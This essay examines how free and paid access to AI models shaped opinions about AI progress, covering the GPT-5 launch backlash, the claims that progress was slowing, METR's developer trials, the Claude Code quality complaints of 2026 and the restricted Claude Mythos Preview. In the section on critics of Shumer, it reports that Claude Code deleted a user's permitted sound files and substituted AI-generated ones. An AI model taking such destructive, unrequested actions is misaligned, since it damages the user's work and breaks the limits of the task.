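The gap between the variants was large. Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), noted that GPT-5 led the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis at high reasoning effort but ranked below GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from that April, at minimal effort. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, found a similar difference. When he photographed a passage from a novel and asked what was happening in it, GPT-5 sometimes made things up, but it answered accurately when he told it to think longer.

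GPT-5's fast model was the successor to GPT-4o, which o3 had already outclassed on hard problems. An o3 user whose hard question went to the fast model could therefore have got a worse answer than the week before, although a better model was available on the same account.

OpenAI let developers call the reasoning model directly through the API, without the router. Altman said API traffic roughly doubled within 24 hours. This increase may reflect GPT-5's low price rather than a better reception among developers, who paid $1.25 per million tokens (chunks of words) of input, compared with $15 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

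Much of the anger was about losing GPT-4o's personality, not about GPT-5's ability. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user mourned GPT-4o as a source of warmth that had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI soon gave GPT-4o back to Plus subscribers. Someone who misses a chatbot's personality may have no view on whether AI is advancing, but news reports about thousands of unhappy users could easily leave readers thinking that the technology had disappointed.

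### How many people used reasoning models

On 10 August, Altman reported that the share of free users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Before the launch, about 93% of Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model on a given day, although the plan included several. Access and use separately affect what people see. A subscriber who never opened the model menu in July 2025 was talking to GPT-4o, just like someone on a free account. A poll that sorted the two by plan would have recorded a difference in access even though their answers came from the same model.

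The Plus figures also come close to an experiment, because subscribers could choose reasoning models both before and after 7 August, but the default changed. Their daily use of those models more than tripled. Free users, still paying nothing, reached the level at which Plus subscribers had started. This evidence suggests that the default mattered at least as much as the subscription.

But these figures support only limited conclusions. Altman counted people per day, so someone who saved o3 for a hard problem every Monday would have been missing from the count on the other six days. If everyone who used reasoning models did so exactly once a week, a daily share of 7% would mean that 49% of subscribers used them every week. He also didn't say whether the percentages covered everyone with an account or only those who opened ChatGPT that day. The later figures come from the first few days after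 GPT-5's launch, when people were trying things out. The meaning of "using" a reasoning model had also changed, because the router now picked one for people who might not have noticed.

In *You're using ChatGPT all wrong*, Stokel-Walker thought Altman's figures explained why only a third of Americans who had used a chatbot found it extremely or very useful, half the rate among AI experts. He argued that most people were asking hard questions of models that answered without reasoning first. This may be part of the explanation, but nobody had asked the people in Altman's figures what they thought of AI. Experts also use chatbots for different work and have more practice prompting them.

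On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users could still select reasoning themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, cites a source familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning could take minutes. OpenAI said free users preferred the standard chat, though cost was probably also a motive. If the source was right, many people had tried the stronger model and decided it was not worth the wait, and free access could not have changed that.

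### The slowdown stories

New Scientist reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing. The New Yorker asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, wrote on X that his work was done, because nobody honest could still believe that simply scaling models up would lead to AGI.

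Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) gave several reasons for the poor reception. The fast model was much less of an advance than the reasoning model, and the router had sent some questions to the wrong model. GPT-5's greatest strength was coding, which doesn't produce viral examples. OpenAI had also promised a great deal, including the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence for free users. Only the first two reasons concern which model people got.

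People with the best access agreed with the press that GPT-5 was a modest step. The newsletter Understanding AI called it the most capable model its reviewer had used, but not the dramatic breakthrough that people expected from the name. Wildeford described a consensus among evaluators he trusted that it was an incremental improvement. If the disappointment had come mainly from the weaker variant, these people should have been enthusiastic. Many of them did disagree with the press about whether a modest step meant that progress was ending.

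#### Lovely's case against a slowdown

Garrison Lovely, who had complained about the coverage of o3 eight months earlier, replied in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. He mainly objected that people were comparing GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in between, so anyone who kept up had already seen most of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in stages.

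He also questioned the benchmarks behind the New Scientist story. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 solved 0% of problems, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. The second gain had to be smaller than the first because only 33 points were left. Counting failures gives a different impression, since GPT-5 failed about a fifth as many problems as GPT-4. On SWE-Bench Verified, a harder test with more room for improvement, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

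METR's time horizons allow a longer comparison. In the figures Lovely used, GPT-3 had a horizon of nine seconds, GPT-4 five minutes, and GPT-5 two hours and 17 minutes. He conceded that this suggested a relative slowdown, because the horizon grew by 3,230% from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but by 2,640% from GPT-4 to GPT-5. However, the second increase took less time, and the horizon doubled slightly faster during it. From GPT-3 to GPT-4 there were about 5.1 doublings over 34 months, or one every 6.7 months. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 there were about 4.8 over 29 months, or one every 6.1 months.

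#### GPT-5 on METR's trend

Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* relied on the same evidence, noting that GPT-5 fitted METR's exponential trend perfectly. It blamed the poor reception largely on the name. People expected a new GPT number to mean a much bigger model trained with far more computing power, but GPT-5 was a refinement that OpenAI would once have called something like 4.5. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also wrote that GPT-5 was right on track on METR's graph. He thought many people were overreacting, but accepted that forecasts should put somewhat less probability on the fastest routes to AGI.

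The trend also held over short periods. METR had estimated the time horizon of o3, released in April, at about an hour and a half. If the frontier had kept doubling every seven months, METR's long-run rate, it would have reached about two and a quarter hours by August, almost exactly what METR measured for GPT-5.

However, horizons had been growing faster than that since 2024. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that recent progress may have outpaced the long-term trend. If horizons had doubled every four months, GPT-5's would have been about three hours. GPT-5 was therefore on the slower of two plausible trends, which gives some support to Mowshowitz's concession but doesn't suggest that progress had hit a wall.

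Sceptics could have made a better case from METR's other work. In a randomised trial, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR also found that an agent's code often passed automated tests but very rarely passed a human review. These results concern how useful AI was, which can lag well behind test scores. The trial also showed that people who used strong tools every day could badly overestimate how much the tools helped them.

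Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that progress was steady at any given speed, price and level of public availability, but looked faster to people who followed reasoning models than to those who followed quick ones, and faster still to anyone watching premium or internal models. This fits GPT-5 well. Its fast model improved only modestly on GPT-4o, so a journalist who treated that model as the frontier would have seen a slowdown. But the journalists writing these stories also had published benchmarks and could interview people with better access. The Financial Times interviewed Brundage but printed only the half of his remark about companies focusing on applications, leaving out his warning that the technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly" until he complained.

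### David Sacks's post of 9 August

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, posted an essay on X saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." Transformer suggested that the worst result of the botched launch might be to give people like Sacks a false sense of security. This is the most specific claim anyone made about GPT-5 misleading a policymaker.

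David Sacks never mentioned GPT-5 by name in the full text of his argument, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. He attacked the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself and leaves all the others behind. He countered that leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, that companies kept overtaking one another with new releases, and that models were developing different strengths. He also praised the "strong improvement" in quality and warned that the situation could change.

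None of this depended on Sacks's own level of access. He could have used GPT-5 Pro all weekend, with a perfectly working router, and still observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close together. GPT-5 may have strengthened his view by not being far ahead of its competitors, but people on every tier could read about that. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* treated the post as an argument that competition was spreading power among companies, and did not mention GPT-5 either.

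Sacks's argument about jobs was closer to a claim about what using the models is like. He wrote that models needed heavy prompting, and that people had to check the output and repeat the process before getting anything of business value. He concluded that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Someone who mostly used fast chatbots would find this more convincing than someone who gave long tasks to agents. But Sacks cited the investor Balaji Srinivasan for the idea, and gave no indication in the post of which models he had used himself.

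His critics' evidence also didn't address Sacks's main point, which was that no single company was pulling far ahead of the others. METR's trend shows that the best models were improving quickly. Both were probably true in August 2025.

Limited access also weakens his argument, because he could compare only models that companies had released or publicly described. A company whose AI had started to improve itself might well keep its best model in-house while its public products still looked much like its competitors'. Altman had said that very week that OpenAI could release much smarter models. That doesn't mean a take-off was under way, but the clustering of public models was weak evidence against one, and no evidence about later years.

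Tyler Cowen, the economist who published the post on Marginal Revolution, had early access to GPT-5 and was "quite pleased" with it, but he still agreed with Sacks.

### Whether the launch misled policymakers

Some evidence suggests that the story of GPT-5's failure reached Washington. Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety advocacy, wrote that people there were already asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". He said many of them barely used AI. If so, they had probably picked up the story from news or colleagues, and the weaker variant could have misled them only through other people's accounts.

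A few weeks later, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". This is the closest thing to an official statement that the launch had settled whether AGI was imminent. Critics assumed he meant GPT-5, and the timing suggests they were right, but he did not say in the post what had proved the notion wrong. Marcus, who held no government post, argued explicitly in the New York Times that GPT-5's shortcomings called for a rethink of government policy.

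The evidence that the launch changed any decision is much weaker. Lovely noted that soon after Sacks's post, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, which export controls had blocked. But that decision can't have been a response to GPT-5, because Nvidia had announced in mid-July, about three weeks before the launch, that the government had assured it of licences. An arrangement for the government to take 15% of the revenue followed in August.

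Lovely also cited a think-tank researcher's comment in the Financial Times that the administration was helping other countries adopt American AI, probably because it had come to doubt a sudden take-off. The researcher was guessing at officials' motives. The policy also predated GPT-5, since the administration had published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing in January, on his first day back in office.

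Neither Lovely nor Transformer identified a law, order or official document that cited GPT-5's reception. The launch gave a convenient example to officials who already thought that fears of AGI were exaggerated, and it may have made some undecided people in Washington less worried. Timing is almost the only evidence for the stronger claim that the faulty launch misled the government into a different policy.

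### What became of the slowdown story

The predictions of a stall were wrong. When GPT-5 came out, it ranked first of 136 models on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, according to Epoch's *GPT-5*. By mid-2026 it was tied for 71st of 242. GPT-5 scored 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, and the best model has since reached 96%. It scored 22% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best score is now 100%.

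Time horizons also grew faster than the trend that GPT-5 had matched. If they had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's two hours and 17 minutes, they would have reached about ten and a half hours by November 2026, but METR reported 27 hours on its newer tasks.

The White House also changed its attitude. It had ended the Biden-era testing requirements, but in spring 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, it was worried enough about Anthropic's Mythos model to oppose the company's plan to expand access beyond the roughly 50 companies that could then use it.

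## Paid coding agents and free chatbots in early 2026

By February 2026, subscribers to AI services could get coding agents as well as better answers. They could describe a program to an agent and leave it to work for hours, while most free users asked a chatbot a question and read the reply. That month, Matt Shumer told tens of millions of readers that the free versions were over a year out of date. In April, Andrej Karpathy explained more carefully why people disagreed about AI. People with strong models can also misjudge AI, and METR had already measured the size of the error for some of them.

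### What an agent and a chatbot could do

The best-known coding agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A coding agent reads the files in a project, changes the code, runs the program, reads any errors and tries again.

OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex on 2 February. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) describes how Codex used more than 7 million tokens to make a 3D kart-racing game with eight tracks, eight characters and seven computer-controlled opponents, and tested the game by playing it. The "one initial user prompt" that OpenAI mentions was a detailed specification, and Codex then received a stream of generic follow-up instructions, such as to find missing features and add them. A subscriber who gave Codex a one-sentence prompt and no follow-up instructions would probably have got a worse game.

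A free ChatGPT user could do a smaller task, such as pasting in a rental contract, asking which clauses might cost them money, and getting a list within seconds. Shumer suggested nearly the same exercise for lawyers to try after subscribing. The free user could also have asked for the code of a racing game, but would then have had to save the files, run them and paste each error back into the chat. Few people would have finished within the free limit, which FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026) lists as ten messages every five hours for that month. An agent helps far more with the game than with the contract, because the game takes hundreds of small corrections rather than one good answer.

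### Shumer's claim that free versions were a year behind

Shumer runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing tool. He published his essay on 9 February and posted it on X the next day, where it drew more than 55 million views in 24 hours, according to *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026). *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), a version shortened for Fortune, compares the moment to February 2020, when few people saw what Covid would do. Shumer wrote that he now described an app in plain English, left his computer for four hours and came back to finished work. He said the agent wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and fixed what it didn't like. He called the result "usually perfect". He expected lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years, or sooner.

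He argued that people did not see this coming partly because most of them used free versions, which were over a year behind the paid ones. He compared judging AI by those versions to judging smartphones by a flip phone. He advised readers to pay $20 a month, choose the strongest model instead of the default, and spend an hour a day giving it real work. Readers who followed this advice would change their plan, their model and how they used it at once, so if the results amazed them, they could not know which change was responsible.

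Fast Company's *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026) called Shumer's claim about free versions "provably false", and it was false about the age of the models. Free ChatGPT accounts used GPT-5.2 Instant by default, according to a copy of OpenAI's release notes on devicebase, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December, two months before Shumer's essay. Shumer named GPT-5.2 as the best model for ChatGPT subscribers to select, so free users had a version of the model he recommended. Anthropic's free users also had a recent model. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Launches Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Default Model* (2026) reports that the company made Sonnet 4.6 the default for free and paying users on 17 February, less than two weeks after it released the stronger Opus 4.6.

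Shumer's claim holds up better for reasoning. GPT-5.2 Instant answered without working through a problem at length, and since December free users had had to select reasoning themselves. Most probably never did, given that fewer than 1% had used a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5. On a hard problem, a December 2025 model that doesn't reason at length might well do worse than a reasoning model from a year earlier. Some free users may therefore have been a year behind on such problems, but Shumer gave no measurement showing this.

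Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* lists METR's time horizons for software work as 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, from about a year later.

The biggest gap between what most free users and most enthusiasts had seen was in agents. Yet when Shumer's essay came out, free users had access to OpenAI's agent, Codex. OpenAI had opened it to them on 2 February for a limited time, which Altman put at two months, according to Willison. More than a million people downloaded the app in its first week, and eWeek's *1M Downloads Later, OpenAI Hints Codex’s Free Ride Won’t Last* attributes that partly to the free offer. But the app ran only on Macs until March, and OpenAI did not specify which model free accounts would get when it announced the app, three days before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the two models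 that had impressed Shumer. Claude Code still required payment, but *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.6 with expanded coding* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that free Claude accounts could now create files and connect to other services.

For two months, most ChatGPT users went without agents for reasons other than price. Many had never heard of Codex, and others had no software they wanted to write.

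### Karpathy's two reasons for the gap

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, wrote on X in April that people's understanding of AI was diverging. He began with much the same complaint as Shumer. Many people had tried free ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and were still judging AI by it. He mentioned viral videos of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode failing on whether to walk or drive to a car wash. (Anyone who wants their car washed has to bring it.)

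Willison (2026) pointed out that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people realised. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024, which made it a GPT-4o era model. Willison thought people naturally expected that an AI they could talk to would be the smartest one.

Voice mode is a good example of people judging AI by an old model, but it shows little about what they miss by not paying, because subscribers had Advanced Voice Mode too. Someone on the $200 plan who asked the car-wash question aloud could well have got the same silly answer, then typed it and got a sensible one. The user's plan makes more difference to voice now than it did then. On 8 July, OpenAI replaced the voice model with GPT-Live-1 for subscribers and a mini version for free users. Since 9 September, voice has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions, and the choice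 of models depends on the user's plan, according to OpenAI.

#### Why a $200 plan would not close the gap

Karpathy's other reason was the kind of work people do. He wrote that even someone paying $200 a month would see the most dramatic gains in highly technical areas, and much smaller ones in searching, writing and advice.

The first is that computers can check technical work automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. If the problem is to repair a program, software can run the program's tests and mark each attempt pass or fail. Because no person has to grade the attempts, developers can repeat the process on an enormous scale. No such test exists for a condolence letter or for advice about changing careers. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* mentions 2025 rumours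 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" to extend this training to every field, but nothing concrete had come of them by April.

The second cause is money. Businesses pay a lot for technical work, so AI companies assign most of their people to improving it.

Karpathy concluded that two groups were talking past each other. One had used free or old models for everyday questions. The other paid for the best agents, used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research, and could watch them solve problems that would normally take days or weeks.

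These groups differ in both their models and their tasks, so comparing them can't show how much either difference matters. That would require looking at subscribers who ask the best model everyday questions, or free users who give free models technical work. If Karpathy was right about technical work, giving every free user a $200 plan would change fewer minds than Shumer supposed, because someone who uses AI to plan dinners would just get somewhat better dinner plans. The post Karpathy was answering went further, attributing people's awe at AI to how much they used it to code, without mentioning subscriptions.

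In *AI is still both more and less amazing than we think*, Fast Company technology editor Harry McCracken describes talking to the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, about newspaper comics, an everyday subject he knows well. Claude kept crediting cartoonists with the wrong strips and got less accurate as the conversation went on. The same day, he asked three chatbots to critique Shumer's essay. ChatGPT and Gemini gave shallow critiques, but Claude startled him by raising weaknesses he hadn't thought of. The best model looked no better on comics than the free chatbots people laughed at, yet it was clearly ahead of its competitors at critiquing the essay. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it fits Karpathy's account better than Shumer's.

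Evidence also suggests that Karpathy drew the line too sharply. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on professional tasks in fields such as law, manufacturing and health care, and Kahn reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had matched human experts across a diverse range of them. A solicitor with a subscription could therefore have seen real progress without writing any code. But drafting a legal document is still very different from the quick questions that most people ask.

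### The critics' best case

The strongest objection to Shumer concerned reliability. If the best models still make mistakes that users can't predict, then someone who has watched a free chatbot invent a fact has learned something true about the best models too, and has a good reason for a low opinion of them.

In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype" and complained that it gave no data on how often agents built whole apps without errors. Shumer had cited METR's time horizons without mentioning that they are based on a 50% success rate or that the tasks are mostly programming. Marcus also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who is often optimistic about AI and had found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. Claude Code had deleted sound files she had permission to use in a reading app and replaced them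 with AI-generated sounds that were all subtly wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much the 50% criterion matters. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*H*), where *H* is its time horizon. With a horizon of 12 hours, about that of Opus 4.6, it would fail a quarter of five-hour tasks. For 99% reliability, its user would have to stick to tasks of about ten minutes. Real failures are not spread so evenly, but Marcus was right that a 12-hour horizon is far from a guarantee of 12 hours of good work. His objection has weakened with time. At the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November, the same formula gives a failure rate of about one in eight for five-hour tasks.

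Marcus conceded that something had changed. A skilled programmer friend told him that users could now describe a task, let the agent work, and sometimes get the right answer. The friend thought this made agents more dangerous, because people would stop checking their work.

Kahn accepted that AI would transform office work, and had written a book predicting that it would do so by 2029. But he doubted that other professions would follow programming as quickly as Shumer expected, because legal work and treatment plans can't be checked automatically the way code can be with compilers and unit tests. He cited GDPval, where human experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. He inferred that an automatic check on professional work might be wrong a third of the time, which few companies would tolerate. This inference is weak,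 because if experts themselves disagree 29% of the time, a grader that disagrees with them 34% of the time is nearly as good as another expert, and much of the disagreement may be about taste. The figures do support his more basic point that models are harder to train and check where experts can't agree on what good work is.

He also noticed that the most enthusiastic people tended to work alone or at young AI companies. They could connect an agent to everything they had. A bank employee with the same subscription might not be allowed to connect it to anything, and would find it much less useful. Comparing subscription plans would not show this difference.

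In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed with Shumer, and disagreed with Marcus, about how impressive AI was. But they objected to Shumer's fearful tone and to the idea that a few insiders controlled AI. They argued that anyone with a smartphone could type the same plain-English instructions as Shumer for very little money. Both work on AI policy, and they worried that such gloom was pushing legislators towards restrictions. Their argument that AI is cheap and open to all also counts against blaming tiers for the gap in opinion. If $20 is a small obstacle for most Americans, then most of those without a subscription don't want one.

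Fast Company's defence of not paying was the most practical of the replies. It advised subscribing only after running into a specific frustration with the free version, because free users can do a great deal and learn plenty about the state of AI. That seems right for someone deciding how to spend $20, but it is bad advice for someone trying to forecast what AI will do to programmers' jobs. A person who only asks a chatbot quick questions will never run into the frustration that would lead them to try an agent.

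### Whether paying users judge AI well

Shumer treated those who paid for the best tools and used them daily as the people who knew what was coming. In METR's trial in the first half of 2025, developers worked more slowly with AI tools but felt faster, which suggests that daily use can also mislead.

METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. It found that AI slowed them down by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On average, the developers thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, so they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, because the interval nearly reaches zero. Their misjudgement is harder to doubt, because even a 2% slowdown would mean AI had saved them no time.

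Marcus cited this trial against Shumer, which was fair enough, since Shumer's evidence was mostly his own experience. But the developers in it had used tools from early 2025. Anyone who relied on that slowdown in February 2026 was judging current AI by year-old models, which was what Shumer had complained about.

#### METR's second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task times by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. The intervals ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the original developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so neither result was clearly different from zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned against posts that presented the 18% cut as established.

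METR considered the data unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks where AI helped most, and METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. The cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took.

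*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they couldn't tell by how much.

#### What technical workers reported in 2026

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, half of whom regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The two measures can differ because AI makes some low-value work very quick. A researcher might spend an hour instead of a week building an interactive dashboard that the project doesn't need.

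Some of these reports were probably too high. METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and even then METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The trial involved different people and a different question, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about the self-reports.

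METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They also used AI, but they knew that METR had found developers overestimating how much it helped them. METR leans towards thinking this knowledge made their answers more accurate, though it may instead have made them too cautious, or their work may suit AI less. If METR is right, learning about past errors improved people's judgement, which access to strong models had not done. However, the sample was far from random, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and many of the other respondents came from its staff's networks.

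Measures of output give some support to the enthusiasts. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree. On this evidence, programmers who paid for agents in 2026 were probably right that the tools helped them, but probably still overestimated how much.

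### Complaints that Claude had got worse

In March and April 2026, many of Anthropic's heaviest users said that Claude had become careless and forgetful. A senior director at the chip company AMD, apparently Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of how Claude Code's behaviour had changed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). By her account, from late February into early March Claude went from reading many files before making a change to editing almost straight away, and it made more mistakes. She concluded that nobody could trust it with complex engineering.

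Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentioned habituation as one theory, in which people get used to what once seemed magical and then notice its flaws. Users on the top tier would be especially prone to this, because they see each new model first and have the most time to get bored with it. Brockman described something similar when he remarked that OpenAI's staff see only flaws in the previous model. Habituation would make these users underrate AI, whereas developers in METR's trial overrated it.

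But three changes explain most of this episode more simply. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to them on 23 April.

| Period in 2026 | Change to Claude Code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Faster but less intelligent answers |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
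| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to keep replies very short | A 3% drop on one coding test |

The models themselves had not changed, and developers who used them through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Habituation should have affected those developers too.

It may still explain part of the discontent. Laurenzo dated the decline from late February, but the first change came on 4 March. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had another explanation for some of her data. He said Anthropic had stopped displaying Claude's full reasoning but had not reduced it. A Microsoft research manager complained of sloppy work even with effort set to the maximum, so the lower default can't have caused his problem, though the bug could have.

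Anthropic's staff had better access than anyone else, but customers found the fault first. Staff could not reproduce it at first in their own use or in tests, partly because an internal experiment interfered. Some were also using a version of Claude Code built for testing new features, and Anthropic promised that more of them would use the exact public version. Insiders may therefore know less than customers about how the current product performs, even if they know more about future models.

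The episode also shows that a subscription is a poor guide to which AI someone is using. A subscriber could pay the same price in late March as in February and get noticeably worse work. Claude Code users could raise the effort setting themselves, and Anthropic added several notices saying so, but most left it on medium. Nolan reports that people using Anthropic's Cowork agent or its desktop app on the Pro plan could not change the setting.

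### OpenClaw and non-technical users

If frontier models impress people mainly through technical work, agents should not have impressed non-technical people much. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in late January 2026, is a partial test of this. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can do chores like sorting email. Users connect it to a model of their choice, often a paid one.

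Karpathy relayed a suggestion that OpenClaw caused such excitement because it gave many non-technical people, who had known AI only as the ChatGPT website, their first experience of the latest agents. If that is right, it would be evidence that people don't have to write code to be impressed by AI. An agent can empty an inbox, which a chatbot can't, even if the underlying model writes no better emails than last year's. The reaction would also resemble the one to ChatGPT in 2022, when a new way of using an existing model reached people who had ignored the earlier way.

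The evidence for this is thin. Karpathy was repeating what someone had told him, and he gave no figures on who the users were. Installing OpenClaw in its early weeks meant typing commands into a terminal and arranging access to a model, which would have stopped most people who had only used a chatbot. Many of the supposedly non-technical users were probably hobbyists or people who had software-related jobs. They also could not have been a large share of the public, since only 9% of AI users in the March poll had ever used an agent.

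Those who did get it working had also chosen to try it, so they were more likely than most to be pleased with it. A better test would give agents to people who had not sought one out. OpenAI has since made that easier. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by August 2026 free accounts had limited use of both Codex and Work, the agent for documents and spreadsheets, although they could open Work only in the desktop app.

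## Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026: judging a model that few could use

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Within ten days it was the main topic at a meeting of the world's finance ministers and central bankers, most of whom had no way of trying it. The reactions to ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 came after their free release, but this one came about two months before the public could use even a related model. People therefore had to rely on documents, briefings and one another.

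### What Anthropic announced

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws worried Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The model could also work out how to exploit many of these flaws, mostly without human guidance.

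The same skill is useful to defenders, who can repair a flaw once they know about it. Anthropic therefore began a restricted preview called Project Glasswing. Its 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits, on terms that limited the model to cybersecurity work.

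Anthropic's staff had the model first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates internal use of an early version to 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Many partners had also been using the model for several weeks when it was announced.

People without access to the model got documents about it instead. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale. It also gave technical details of a few flaws that developers had already repaired. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a hidden text. When Anthropic later reveals the text, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text has not been changed. Anthropic promised a public report on the project within 90 days.

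Anthropic may have given up less than it appeared to by withholding the model. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

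### What people without access could examine

| Evidence | Who produced it | Their interest | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card and launch post | Anthropic | It sells the model | Only the few flaws that developers had repaired |
| Partners' statements | Organisations in the preview | Free credits; some sell Claude or security products | Hardly ever |
| Simulated attacks | UK AI Security Institute | A government body that needs developers' cooperation to test models early | Not directly, but it tested other models the same way |
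| Disclosed flaws | Anthropic, then the people who maintain the software | Maintainers have little reason to exaggerate | Yes, once published |

In April, hardly anything in the last row existed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, searched the public database of software flaws and found only 40 records that might involve Anthropic's researchers. According to daily.dev, which summarised a report in The Register, he could tie just one directly to Glasswing. There was a good reason to hold records back, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, but readers therefore had to take the word "thousands" on trust.

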